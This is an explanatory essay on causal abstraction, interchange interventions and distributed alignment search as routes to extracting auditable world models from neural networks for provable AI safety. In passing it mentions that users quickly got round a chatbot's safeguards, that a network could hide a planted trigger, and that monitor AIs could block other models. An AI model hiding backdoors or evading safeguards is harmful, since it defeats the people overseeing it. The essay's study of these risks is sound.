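# Causal abstraction as a way to extract verifiable models from neural networks

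## What does a safety proof need from a world model, and why look for one inside a network?

Causal abstraction is a formal account of when a small, readable model of causes and effects correctly describes what a large neural network computes. Researchers use it to test their explanations of trained networks by altering part of a network's internal state during a run and checking whether the output changes as the small model predicts. Other computer scientists want to prove mathematically that AI systems are safe, which requires a trustworthy model of the world in which the system acts. Such models are hard to build by hand, but a network that copes well with an environment may already contain one. Causal abstraction may be a way to extract it in a form that people can check.

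### Activations, weights and causal models

A neural network is a long calculation done in stages called layers. The input, such as text or an image, becomes a list of numbers, and each layer computes new numbers from the ones before. The numbers the layers compute in a given run are the activations. The weights are the fixed multipliers in the calculation, and training sets them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

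Anyone who holds the weights can reproduce every activation exactly without knowing what the network is computing. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) give one reason in *Opening the AI black box*. Their networks read a sequence one item at a time and carry a list of numbers *h*, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Suppose the new state is *Wh + Vx + b*, where *x* is the current item, and the output depends on *Uh*. For any invertible matrix *A*, replacing *W* with *AWA*⁻¹, *V* with *AV*, *b* with *Ab* and *U* with *UA*⁻¹ turns every hidden state *h* into *Ah*. The *A*s cancel in the output, so the network behaves exactly as before. Infinitely many sets of weights therefore produce the same behaviour, and the random starting point of training determines which of them comes out, so the weights look like noise even when the algorithm is simple.

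Reading the activations one at a time does not help much either. Barez and colleagues describe how a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so we cannot assign each neuron a single meaning.

People instead want a description with few parts, each with a name. A causal model can provide that. It is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. For example, a house might have a boiler that switches on whenever the outdoor temperature is below 15 degrees and, while running, keeps the room 12 degrees warmer than the air outside. On a 5-degree day the boiler runs and the room reaches 17 degrees. On a 25-degree day the boiler stays off and the room is 25 degrees. Someone who had only these readings would notice that the room is cooler when the boiler runs, and might wrongly conclude that the boiler cools it.

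An intervention resolves this by forcing a variable to a chosen value and recomputing everything that depends on it. If we force the boiler off on the cold day, the room drops to 5 degrees and the weather stays the same. Most safety questions are about interventions, because they concern what would happen if a system did something, including things it has never done before.

A neural network is itself a causal model. Every activation is a variable, and the weights determine how the variables affect one another. Experimenters can intervene on any activation and rerun the network, which they can't do so freely with a power grid or a patient. Causal abstraction compares this enormous model with a high-level model, which is a small, readable model that someone proposes as a description of the network.

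### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the research programme that calls for a world model. It argues that testing cannot give high confidence that an AI system is safe. Evaluators spent months on ChatGPT before its release, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day. A network could also contain a planted trigger that is cryptographically hard to find. The paper draws a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

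A guaranteed safe system, on their definition, comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- The *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* is the procedure that establishes that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model, and produces a certificate that others can check.

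The guarantee may be a full proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation, but either way it holds only relative to the world model. It is worth very little if the model describes the wrong world, and even small errors add up over many steps. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably satisfies the specification over *n* steps will satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps and about 37% after 1,000.

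Some specifications can be checked without a world model. If a machine synthesises DNA, a verifier can check the rule "never make a sequence on this list" using only the list and the machine's program, because the rule concerns only the machine's outputs. The rule "never make anything that could start an epidemic" also concerns what happens after the sequence leaves the machine. To check it, somebody has to supply a world model that describes what organism a given sequence yields, whether that organism infects people, and how it spreads. Without one, the verifier can only relate inputs to outputs, and most of what people mean by harm happens after the output.

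The world model has to include the quantities that the specification mentions and cover every future effect that bears on them, erring on the side of too many possibilities, but it does not have to be complete. It also has to represent both Bayesian uncertainty, where one can attach probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, where one cannot. Human behaviour is especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a model of people that is both readable and highly accurate, and suggest giving a set of possible behaviours for each person and making the verifier check every one. That is safe, but a larger set makes it harder to prove that anything useful is allowed.

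### Six levels of world model

The same paper ranks ways of getting a world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | What serves as the world model | What backs it up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing explicit; assumptions sit in the training data and the implementation | Nothing |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The accuracy of its predictions |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models | Checks that it gives enough credence to specific human-made models |
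| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, possibly machine-generated | A full audit by human experts in the field |
| 4 | Models of real phenomena that soundly abstract fundamental physics, meaning that they leave out nothing the real system can do | Formal proof |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | No model to back up |

The important step here is from level 1 to levels 2 and 3. A black-box simulator, at level 1, may predict very well, but nobody can inspect its assumptions or find out where they stop holding. At levels 2 to 4, before level 5 removes the need for a world model, the model has parts that people can examine.

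Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers and other settings that they know or control, and Dalrymple and colleagues place that work at level 4 or 5. They do not expect hand-written models to cover the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. Modelling even a bounded domain takes a lot of labour. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, one team in the British programme interviewed more than 80 people in the biopharmaceutical supply chain as a step towards building mathematical models of its processes.

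The Safeguarded AI programme is a fair measure of the agenda's progress. It has £59 million from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, and Dalrymple was its first director. ARIA funds theory teams, listed in its *Funded projects*, to define formal languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates. The original plan also included a machine-learning effort to build AI that could use those languages, but ARIA cancelled it in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than expected and that many of the necessary capabilities would probably arrive anyway.

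Ammann's updated programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million for machine learning into tools for formal modelling and proof. Ammann, who took over as director, also thinks countries are less likely to agree in time to deploy powerful AI only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". The first applications are now in cybersecurity, where eight projects share £22 million, and ARIA has dropped a planned second funding call for systems that control physical processes. The programme ends in 2027.

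This is sensible, but it avoids the hardest part of the world-model problem. Dalrymple and colleagues' worked example is translating a program securely from one language to another, where the world model consists of constraints on the program's inputs and a list of what an attacker can do. A hospital or a power market can't be described so briefly.

Other groups have continued to work on the wider problem. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the 2024 definition, launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, as Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports. By July 2026 LawZero had a formal safety case for a non-agentic AI that would monitor and block other models, according to Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026). *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also lists world models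 with formal guarantees as a research priority and notes that they remain challenging to construct.

### Getting the model out of a network

If people cannot write the model, perhaps a neural network can learn it. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes training a neural network to do a task, converting what it has learned into ordinary code, proving that the code meets a specification, and deploying the code instead of the network.

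Tegmark and Omohundro think this is possible because of how they explain the success of neural networks. They argue that networks succeed because they are differentiable, which makes them easy to train, and that the networks' opacity contributes nothing. A network's error changes smoothly as its weights change, so a computer can calculate the slope for every weight and repeatedly take a small step downhill. Python programs have no slope to follow, and changing one symbol usually breaks them, so a search for a good program has to go through a number of candidates that grows exponentially with the program's length. Once training ends, the slope is no longer useful, and the network is just one of several ways to run the algorithm. They therefore expect that verified software could replace the network with no loss of performance.

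The argument is sound about training, but its prediction about performance is weaker because it assumes that what the network learned can be written as a program of manageable size. That assumption could fail. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the example of a physicist, who can typically program a rocket-steering algorithm they have discovered but not the image processing they use to recognise their own mother. Extraction might likewise recover algorithms of the first kind but not the second.

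Michaud and colleagues made an early attempt to automate the whole process on a very small scale. Their method, MIPS, trains the smallest recurrent network it can find that solves a task perfectly, then uses symmetries like the one above to bring the weights into a standard form. Next it looks for clusters among the hidden states and treats them as bits or whole numbers, which turns the network into a lookup table. Finally it searches for a short formula that reproduces the table and writes it out as Python. When the task was adding two binary numbers, the hidden states fell into four tight clusters, one for each combination of the digit to write down and the digit to carry. The network had learned the addition method taught in school, and MIPS could recover that method without being given it in advance.

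MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to write code from example inputs and outputs, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not, so together they solved 43. This was decent evidence that a trained network can yield programs that a language model of 2024 would miss. We can infer little from this about large networks, because the tasks involved short lists of whole numbers and the team left out any task that its networks failed to learn perfectly. The method also tries every way of matching bit patterns to clusters, which means 24 possibilities for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.

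The obvious alternative to looking inside a network is to have a language model write the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rate this option at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit the result. A language model trained on human code tends to write readable code, and it does most of the work. They expect predictive accuracy to be the main difficulty.

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, sketches how this might work for a delivery robot in a warehouse. A language model turns the robot's observations into a program in a formal modelling language, a model checker looks for violations of the specification, and the language model uses any counterexamples to revise the program. No experiment has tested this proposal yet. Delgrange also acknowledges that the model checker can't detect hazards missing from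 the program. For example, the learned model might predict that a rarely used shortcut is safe, although forklifts drive there. Delgrange proposes to keep estimating how far the model can be trusted in each region, and to mark the shortcut as uncertified.

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro worried that only a system at roughly human level could write its own black-box knowledge as code, so this route would arrive too late. That worry is less convincing now that AI agents, according to Ammann, produce more software in an hour than human teams used to produce in months. For any domain that people have described in textbooks, having AI write the world model directly looks like the easier way to get a first draft.

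Extraction still has two advantages. A network trained on raw sensor data may have learned regularities that no text describes and that a language model therefore cannot copy. Experimenters can also test an extracted model in an unusual way, by intervening on the network as often as they like and checking whether the model's predictions hold. The two routes could also be combined, with a language model proposing the high-level model and experimenters using interventions to test whether the network works that way.

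A tested causal abstraction might serve as the world model in a safety proof. This would mean starting from a trained simulator at level 1 and extracting a causal model that experts could audit at level 3. That is more ambitious than what Tegmark and Omohundro proposed, which was to replace the network with extracted code. Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss distilling networks into code, but they do so in their discussion of the verifier, as a way to make the AI system itself easier to check.

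For that to work, the model would have to genuinely match the network, the errors in that match would need a known limit, and the model would have to describe the environment as well as how the network handles its inputs. Dalrymple and colleagues argue, as one reason for optimism, that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. That would not mean people could read such a model out of the network. As of November 2026, Barez and colleagues still see a clear gap between explaining a network's mechanisms and guaranteeing its safety, partly because an explanation can identify one real causal pathway and miss others that produce the same behaviour.

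## What does it mean for a network to implement a high-level causal model?

Two systems can produce the same output for every input and still compute it differently. Causal abstraction therefore compares the network and the high-level model under interventions.

### Two networks that add three numbers

Suppose a network reads three digits, *a*, *b* and *c*, and outputs their sum. It might add *a* and *b* first and then add *c*, as a person would. We can write this hypothesis as a high-level model with one intermediate variable, *S* = *a* + *b*, and the output *S* + *c*. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) used this example to introduce their method in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They also built a tiny network in which the hypothesis looks true but is false. Between the input and the output it has three neurons:

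- *p* = *a* + *b*
- *q* = *a* + *b* + *c*
- *r* = *c*

The output is a copy of *q*, and *p* and *r* have no effect on it. We call this the copy network. The split network is the same except for its final weights, which make the output *p* + *r*.

On all 1,000 possible inputs, the two networks have the same activations at *p*, *q* and *r* and the same output, so we can't tell them apart by watching them run. With so few neurons, we could work out which one uses *S* from the weights. That stops working in a large network, but intervening still works. If we feed in (1, 2, 3) and force *p* to 9, the split network outputs 9 + 3 = 12, while the copy network still outputs 6, so only the split network uses *S*.

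### Exact transformations

The formal theory started with the more general question of when two causal models of the same system, one more detailed than the other, are consistent. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) answered that the two models should predict the same effects of interventions, and called this relation an exact transformation.

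It uses two maps. The map τ (tau) takes a complete state of the detailed model, meaning a value for every variable, and returns a complete state of the high-level model. The map ω (omega) takes an intervention on the detailed model and returns an intervention on the high-level model. Write *N*(*i*) for the state that the detailed model reaches after intervention *i*, and *H*(*j*) for the state that the high-level model reaches after intervention *j*. The high-level model is an exact transformation if, for every permitted intervention *i*,

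τ(*N*(*i*)) = *H*(ω(*i*))

On the left we intervene and then translate the result. On the right we translate the intervention and then run the high-level model.

In the split network, let *i* be "set the inputs to (1, 2, 3) and force *p* to 9". The network then outputs 12, and its state translates to *S* = 9 with output 12. If we translate the intervention first, it becomes "set the inputs to (1, 2, 3) and force *S* to 9", and the high-level model also outputs 12. In the copy network, the left side of the equation has an output of 6 and the right side has an output of 12, so the equation fails. Rubenstein and colleagues compare probability distributions because their models include chance. We can compare single states because a network's activations are fixed once we choose the input.

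An exact transformation comes with a list of permitted interventions, and the equation has to hold only for those. The list is needed because not every low-level intervention has an obvious high-level counterpart. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives the example of 99 voters in three groups of 33, whom a campaign tries to sway with two advertisements. The high-level model keeps only the three group totals and the winner. Airing an advertisement has an obvious counterpart in this model, but forcing voter 3 to vote yes does not, because it doesn't determine the group's total.

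Beckers and Halpern show that this makes the definition too easy to satisfy. They take two unrelated models, allow no interventions in either, and fix the starting conditions of each, so each model reaches only one state. If τ maps every state of one model to the single state that the other reaches, the equation holds, and each model is an exact transformation of the other.

Another of their examples has two switches, X and Y. In one model Y copies X, and in the other the switches are independent. Suppose we permit only setting X in the copying model, and only setting both switches to the same position in the independent model. Then ω can pair these interventions, and again each model is an exact transformation of the other. The models differ in what happens when we set X alone, but we don't permit that intervention in the independent model. Similarly, the claim that a high-level model "matches"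 a network means little until we know which interventions it covers.

### Constructive abstraction

Beckers and Halpern add requirements that rule out such examples. The equation must hold for every probability distribution over starting conditions. The map τ must send at least one detailed state to each high-level state. τ alone determines which interventions correspond, so nobody can choose ω to hide a difference between the models. In the stricter versions, every high-level intervention also needs a counterpart in the detailed model.

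The strictest version, and the one they expect to be most useful, is constructive abstraction. Each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, and the groups don't overlap. Another of their examples shows what goes wrong when they do. A detailed model describes an object by its velocity, height and mass, and a high-level model describes it by its kinetic and potential energy. Both energies depend on the mass, so the groups overlap. If we set the mass to a new value, any pair of energies is still possible with a suitable velocity and height, so the intervention translates to no intervention at the high level. But the object's actual energies change, so the equation fails.

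Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) adapt this theory to neural networks in *Causal Abstraction*. Their alignment map has two parts. The first assigns each low-level variable to a high-level variable, or to a leftover group if the high-level model ignores it. The second is a value map for each high-level variable, which converts patterns of activations into values of that variable. Together these determine τ and ω. The high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network if the equation above holds for every intervention that sets whole groups to values for which the value maps are defined.

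For the split network, the group for *S* contains only *p*, and the value map leaves its activation unchanged. The inputs and the output match their counterparts, and *q* and *r* go in the leftover group. In a large network, the group for *S* might have hundreds of neurons, and many slightly different activation patterns might map to the value 9. Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment map combines three operations: ignoring variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one.

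Geiger and colleagues also connect causal abstraction to abstract interpretation, an existing method for proving that programs are correct. A verifier runs a program on simplified values, such as "positive" or "between 0 and 18", to prove something about all its possible runs. They show that we can treat this as a special case of constructive abstraction in which each high-level variable matches a single low-level variable. This is encouraging for using high-level models in proofs, although verifiers start from a program whose variables already have known meanings.

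Researchers have to work out what a network's activations mean. They can build the value map for *S* by running the network and the high-level model on the same inputs and pairing each activation with the value of *S*. This fails if the same activation pairs with two different values. For example, a neuron that holds only *a* has activation 4 on both (4, 5, 6) and (4, 1, 6), but *S* is 9 on the first input and 5 on the second.

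A constructive abstraction can map a group of neurons to one high-level variable even if the network hasn't computed that variable's value at that point. Suppose a network stores two of its three inputs, *a* and *b*, in separate neurons and adds all three only at the end. We can group the two neurons and let the value map add their values, which satisfies the definition although the network hasn't added anything yet. The abstraction therefore shows that the rest of the network depends on these neurons only through *a* + *b*, not that the network has already computed the sum there.

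The high-level model can also be much simpler than the network's wiring. In a fully connected network, every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next, so the neurons that represent *S* will usually receive input from *c* too, and their activations may be correlated with *c*. This is compatible with *S* = *a* + *b* as long as the later layers don't use the information about *c*.

### Interchange interventions

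To test a hypothesis about a real network, experimenters need to set *S* to 9, but they usually don't know which pattern of activations represents 9. An interchange intervention solves this problem by copying the pattern from another run in which *S* was 9.

It needs two inputs, a base and a source. Take (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source. The experimenter does the following:

1. Run the network on the source and record the activations at the site where *S* is supposed to be.
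2. Run the network on the base, but replace the activations at that site with the recorded ones.
3. Let everything after the site recompute, and read the output.
4. Do the same in the high-level model, by giving *S* its source value of 9 while *c* keeps its base value of 3. This predicts 12.

More formally, let *x* be the base, *x′* the source and *L* the site. Write *f*(*x*, *x′*) for the network's output on *x* when *L* has the activations it would have on *x′*. Write *g*(*x*, *x′*) for the high-level model's output on *x* when *S* has the value it would have on *x′*. The hypothesis predicts that

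*f*(*x*, *x′*) = *g*(*x*, *x′*) for every *x* and *x′*

In the addition example, *g* is *a′* + *b′* + *c*, where primes mark values from the source input. The 1,000 possible inputs form a million ordered pairs, and a computer could try them all.

One base-source pair is not enough, as this table shows. It gives the output for the base (1, 2, 3) with two different sources, depending on what the site carries and the network then uses.

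| What the site contributes to the output | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 12 |
| Nothing (an inert site) | 6 | 6 |
| *a* only | 9 | 9 |
| *c* only | 9 | 3 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 6 |
| *a* + *b* + *c* | 15 | 9 |

The hypothesis predicts 12 for both sources. With the source (4, 5, 6), an inert site or a site that carries only *a* would not give 12. But a site that carries *b* + *c* would, because each number in this source is 3 higher than in the base. With the source (4, 5, 0), a site that carries *b* + *c* would not give 12 either.

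Some pairs provide very little evidence. Suppose the base is still (1, 2, 3) and the source is (2, 1, 6). *S* is 3 in both, so the high-level model predicts that the swap will leave the output at 6. Swapping an inert site would also leave it at 6, so this pair can't provide any evidence that the site carries *S* or that the network uses it. The pair can still rule out a site that carries the wrong value. For example, a site carrying only *a* would give 7.

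### What interchange intervention accuracy measures and leaves out

Trained networks rarely match a high-level model on every pair, so researchers report how often they do. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which Geiger and other co-authors proposed in 2022, is the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output matches the prediction:

IIA = Pr( *f*(*x*, *x′*) = *g*(*x*, *x′*) ), with the pair (*x*, *x′*) drawn from a chosen distribution

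If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA is the share of inputs on which the network and the high-level model give the same output.

An IIA score means little without a baseline. In the addition example, two random inputs have the same *S* 6.7% of the time, so an inert site scores 6.7%. This baseline is low because *S* has 19 possible values, and it would be at least 50% if *S* had only two equally common values. Geiger and colleagues therefore singled out "impactful" pairs in their 2021 experiments, meaning pairs for which the high-level model predicts a changed output. An inert site fails on every impactful pair if the network and the high-level model agree when there is no intervention.

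Even a high score on impactful pairs guarantees less than constructive abstraction, partly because IIA compares only outputs, while the equation for constructive abstraction has to hold for every high-level variable. Suppose the task is to say whether a total is above 10, and the high-level model has another variable for that total, *T* = *S* + *c*. After a swap, the model predicts that *T* is 12 and the answer is yes. If the network's activations for *T* represent 14 instead, the network still answers yes, and IIA counts a success. The wrong value would be a serious error in a proof that relied on *T*.

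IIA also depends on which pairs the experimenters sample. They can test every pair of three-digit inputs, but there are too many English sentences to do the same. If an adding network goes wrong only when the source has *a* = *b* = 9 and the base has *c* = 9, it fails on one pair in 1,000. A random sample of 1,000 pairs would miss the fault about 37% of the time, and the experimenters would then report a perfect score. How much such rare failures matter depends on how we measure approximate error, for example by the average or the worst case.

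Finally, interchange interventions use only activations that the network reaches on some input. In the split network, *p* is always between 0 and 18, so if someone added a rule that makes the output 0 whenever *p* is above 18, no interchange intervention on *p* would detect it. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) treat the relation that these interventions test as separate and weaker, and call it interchange abstraction. They show that it is constructive abstraction restricted to activations that the network produces.

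The restriction is reasonable because arbitrary activations can put a network into a state it would never otherwise enter, and its behaviour there may be irrelevant to how it normally works. But "normally" here means on the inputs the experimenters had in mind. If a user gives the adding network the number 20, *p* will leave its tested range, and we can no longer predict the output from the earlier successes. This is a drawback for safety, where unfamiliar inputs are often the ones people worry about.

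### Why interventions show more than probes

Before interchange interventions, researchers often used probes to look for variables. A probe is a small model trained to predict some property from a network's activations. If it can predict *a* + *b* from a group of neurons, those neurons contain information about *a* + *b*.

In the copy network, a probe on *p* would be perfectly accurate, because *p* is *a* + *b*. Yet *p* has no effect on the output. A swap at *p* reveals this, because the output stays at 6. Geiger and colleagues built this network to show that probes can succeed on information the network never uses.

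Other methods do measure causal effects but summarise them in too little detail. Integrated gradients, for example, gives each neuron a score for its contribution to the output. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that adds 3, 4, 5 and 2, with one neuron holding 3 + 4 and another holding 5 + 2. Both neurons get a score of 7, although they hold sums of different inputs. An interchange intervention can distinguish them if the source input differs from the original only in the first two numbers, because then only swapping the neuron that holds 3 + 4 changes the output.

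Probes can still help narrow down where *S* might be, and they take little compute and do not require a complete hypothesis about how the network works. However, a probe cannot establish that the network uses a variable, which is what matters for a world model.

### An early test on a language network

Geiger introduced interchange interventions with other co-authors in 2020. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues connected them to the theory of constructive abstraction and used them in experiments on natural language inference. In this task, a network reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "every silly professor sells not every book" neither implies nor contradicts "every silly professor sells not every chair".

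The sentences came from templates with many combinations of "every", "some", "no", "not every", negation and adjectives. A program based on logic produced the correct answers and also served as the high-level model. It compares matching words in the two sentences, combines the results into relations between phrases, and continues up a tree until it reaches the relation between the whole sentences.

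The team trained two networks on 500,000 examples. One used BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of ordinary text. The other was a BiLSTM, an older design, trained from scratch. BERT got 88.50% of the test examples right, while the BiLSTM got 46.32%, despite scoring 99.42% on its training examples.

The experimenters then looked for the program's intermediate variables inside the networks. One such variable is the relation between the objects of the two sentences. If both sentences in the base input are "every baker eats some bread", the objects are identical and the answer is that the first sentence implies the second. If the source input has unrelated objects, such as a book and a chair, the high-level model predicts that swapping in their relation will change the base's answer to "neither". The experimenters copied the activations at a chosen layer and word position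 from the source run to the base run and checked whether the network's answer changed as predicted.

They did this for 14 intermediate variables in 11 of BERT's layers, at word positions where each variable seemed likely to be represented. They used 1,000 examples that the network already answered correctly, and tried all one million ordered pairs of these examples. Each of the 154 combinations of variable and layer took 1.15 hours on average.

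Geiger and colleagues looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap, in both directions, matched the high-level model, rather than reporting a single accuracy for all pairs. For almost all the variables, this set was substantial in BERT and much smaller in the BiLSTM. The best site for the relation between objects was in BERT's fourth layer, at the position of the adjective that describes the object in the first sentence. Probes detected the same relation at nearly every site the team examined, but interventions succeeded at only a few. The team concluded that BERT partially realises the structure of the logic program.

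BERT implemented the high-level model only partially, even though its training data included separate examples for the phrases inside each sentence, labelled with the relations that the high-level model computes. Without these examples, BERT's accuracy fell to 54.51%. BERT was therefore trained on the same variables that the researchers later found in it, so we should expect a weaker match in a network trained only on final answers.

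They also chose the sets generously. They searched for the largest set on which the hypothesis works, which does not show that it will work on a new sentence. They required only one impactful pair in each set, so many of the other successes could have come from swaps that were supposed to change nothing. They tested each variable in a separate high-level model with no other intermediate variables, so the results do not show that BERT runs the whole tree at once.

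The experiments are still decent evidence that BERT stored some of these relations and used them to answer. However, they could not isolate a relation very precisely, because each swap replaced all the activations at a layer and word position, including anything else BERT had stored there.

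## How is a variable found when it is spread across many neurons?

The BERT experiments swapped all the activations at a layer and word position. To isolate a variable more precisely, experimenters have to swap less than that. Swapping only a few neurons usually won't isolate the variable, because trained networks rarely keep a variable in its own set of neurons.

### Why variables and neurons don't line up

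*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. A common explanation is superposition, in which a layer has to represent more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons, so the features share neurons. This works as long as only a few features are present at a time and the network can tolerate some interference. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if later layers can only read them linearly.

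Neurons can also have several meanings even when there are enough of them for every feature to have its own. We can think of the activations of *n* neurons as a point in *n*-dimensional space, with one axis for each neuron. A feature can correspond to any direction in that space, not only to an axis. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that features can have directions at right angles to one another, so that they don't interfere, and still make neurons respond to several of them because the directions are rotated relative to the axes. A neuron with several meanings therefore does not prove that superposition is the cause, as Barez and colleagues also caution.

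If the directions are at right angles, we can separate the features exactly by choosing new axes.

### A two-neuron example

Suppose two neurons store two numbers, *x* and *y*, as

*n*₁ = (*x* + *y*)/√2 and *n*₂ = (*x* − *y*)/√2

Later layers can recover *x* as (*n*₁ + *n*₂)/√2 and *y* as (*n*₁ − *n*₂)/√2. The base has *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, and the source has *x* = 3 and *y* = 5. We want to copy *x* from the source and leave *y* alone, which should give *x* = 3 and *y* = 0.

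| | *n*₁ | *n*₂ | *x* | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| Source | 5.66 | −1.41 | 3 | 5 |
| Base after swapping neuron 1 | 5.66 | 0.71 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Base after swapping along the direction of *x* | 2.12 | 2.12 | 3 | 0 |

Swapping neuron 1 produces values of *x* and *y* that occur in neither input. Swapping neuron 2 doesn't work either, because both neurons mix the two numbers.

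Turning the axes by 45° gives the new coordinates (*n*₁ + *n*₂)/√2, which is *x*, and (*n*₂ − *n*₁)/√2, which is −*y*. The base becomes (1, 0) and the source becomes (3, −5). Copying the source's first coordinate into the base gives (3, 0), and turning the axes back gives the activations in the last row. This changes the activations of both neurons but only one variable, *x*.

A slightly wrong angle gives a slightly wrong result. At 40°, the same swap gives *x* = 3.42 and *y* = 0.21. The error shrinks smoothly as the angle approaches 45°, so a computer can find the right angle by gradient descent, which is also used to train neural networks.

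Without the rotation, we might reject a true hypothesis. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that rotates its two inputs by 20° and then computes whether both are true, correctly on every input. If we run it on "false, true" but replace the first neuron's value with its value from "true, true", the network still outputs "false", while the high-level model predicts "true". If we undo the 20° rotation before swapping, every swap gives the output that the high-level model predicts.

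### Distributed alignment search

In a real network nobody knows the angle in advance, and there may be thousands of dimensions. Geiger, Wu and their co-authors proposed distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the rotation. It works as follows:

1. Choose a site, such as the activations at one layer and word position, and a subspace size *k*.
2. Run the network on a base and a source, and record the activations at the site.
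3. Multiply both sets of activations by a matrix *R*, which rotates them.
4. Replace the first *k* rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source.
5. Rotate back and run the rest of the network.
6. Compare the network's answer with the high-level model's prediction for the same swap, and adjust *R* to bring the two closer.
7. Repeat with many other pairs, then measure IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

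If *b* and *s* are the base and source activations, the new activations are

*h* = *R*⁻¹( *m* ∘ *Rs* + (1 − *m*) ∘ *Rb* )

Here *m* is a list with 1 in the first *k* places and 0 in the rest, and ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry. *R* must be orthogonal, so it can rotate or reflect the space but not stretch it. To align several variables at once, experimenters give each variable its own block of coordinates and its own source.

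The training loss is

*L*(*R*) = −Σ log *p*(*g*)

The sum runs over the training pairs, *g* is the answer the high-level model predicts after the swap, and *p*(*g*) is the probability the network gives that answer. A pair adds 0.11 to the loss if this probability is 0.9, and 2.30 if it is 0.1.

DAS trains only *R* and keeps the network's weights and the high-level model fixed, so the network learns nothing new. But DAS can find a subspace that produces the right answers for the wrong reason. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps like *R* can link unrelated features so that together they behave like the variable.

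### The first experiments

Geiger, Wu and their co-authors first tried DAS on a small network that receives four objects and outputs true if the first two and the last two both match, or if neither pair does. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, while (A, B, C, C) is false. The high-level model has two intermediate variables, one for whether each pair matches. The network answered perfectly, including on objects it had not seen in training.

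With 16 neurons per layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 for the two variables in the first layer. A search through groups of neighbouring neurons reached 0.60, and replacing the learned rotation with the nearest one that does not mix neurons gave 0.73. Chance is about 0.50. In the second layer, DAS reached only 0.57, probably because the network had already combined the two variables.

The second task used BERT and pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". Someone in a taxi is in a car, so the first sentence implies the second, but adding "not" to both reverses the implication. The high-level model has one variable for whether the sentences are negated and another for whether the first word implies the second. DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in layer 9, using 256 of the 768 dimensions for each variable. The rotation that keeps neurons whole scored 0.51. The search through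 groups of neurons scored 0.56, but the paper lists the same nine search scores for both tasks, so one set is probably a copying error.

These scores are somewhat inflated because the paper reports the best of three training runs and measures IIA on the training pairs. Still, DAS outscores the methods that swap whole neurons by enough to show that those methods missed structure in the network.

The team also trained a second rotation within each subspace to test whether it could be split. In BERT, the subspace for "the first word implies the second" split into one part for each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. BERT had stored the two words side by side and had not yet computed their relation, like the network that adds *a* and *b* only at the end. In the equality network, the same test scored 0.51, so that subspace held the relation rather than the individual objects. The difference may not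 matter for a safety proof, as long as BERT's later layers use the two words only through their relation.

### The linear representation assumption

DAS assumes that a variable occupies a flat subspace that we can swap without disturbing anything else. This is a version of the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes a strong form, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak form, that they represent some of them that way.

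*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the strong form is almost certainly false for language models, but that a direction approximates many interpretable features well, including sentiment and truthfulness. A plausible reason is that most of a network's operations multiply and add activations, and such operations can easily read a feature that lies along a direction.

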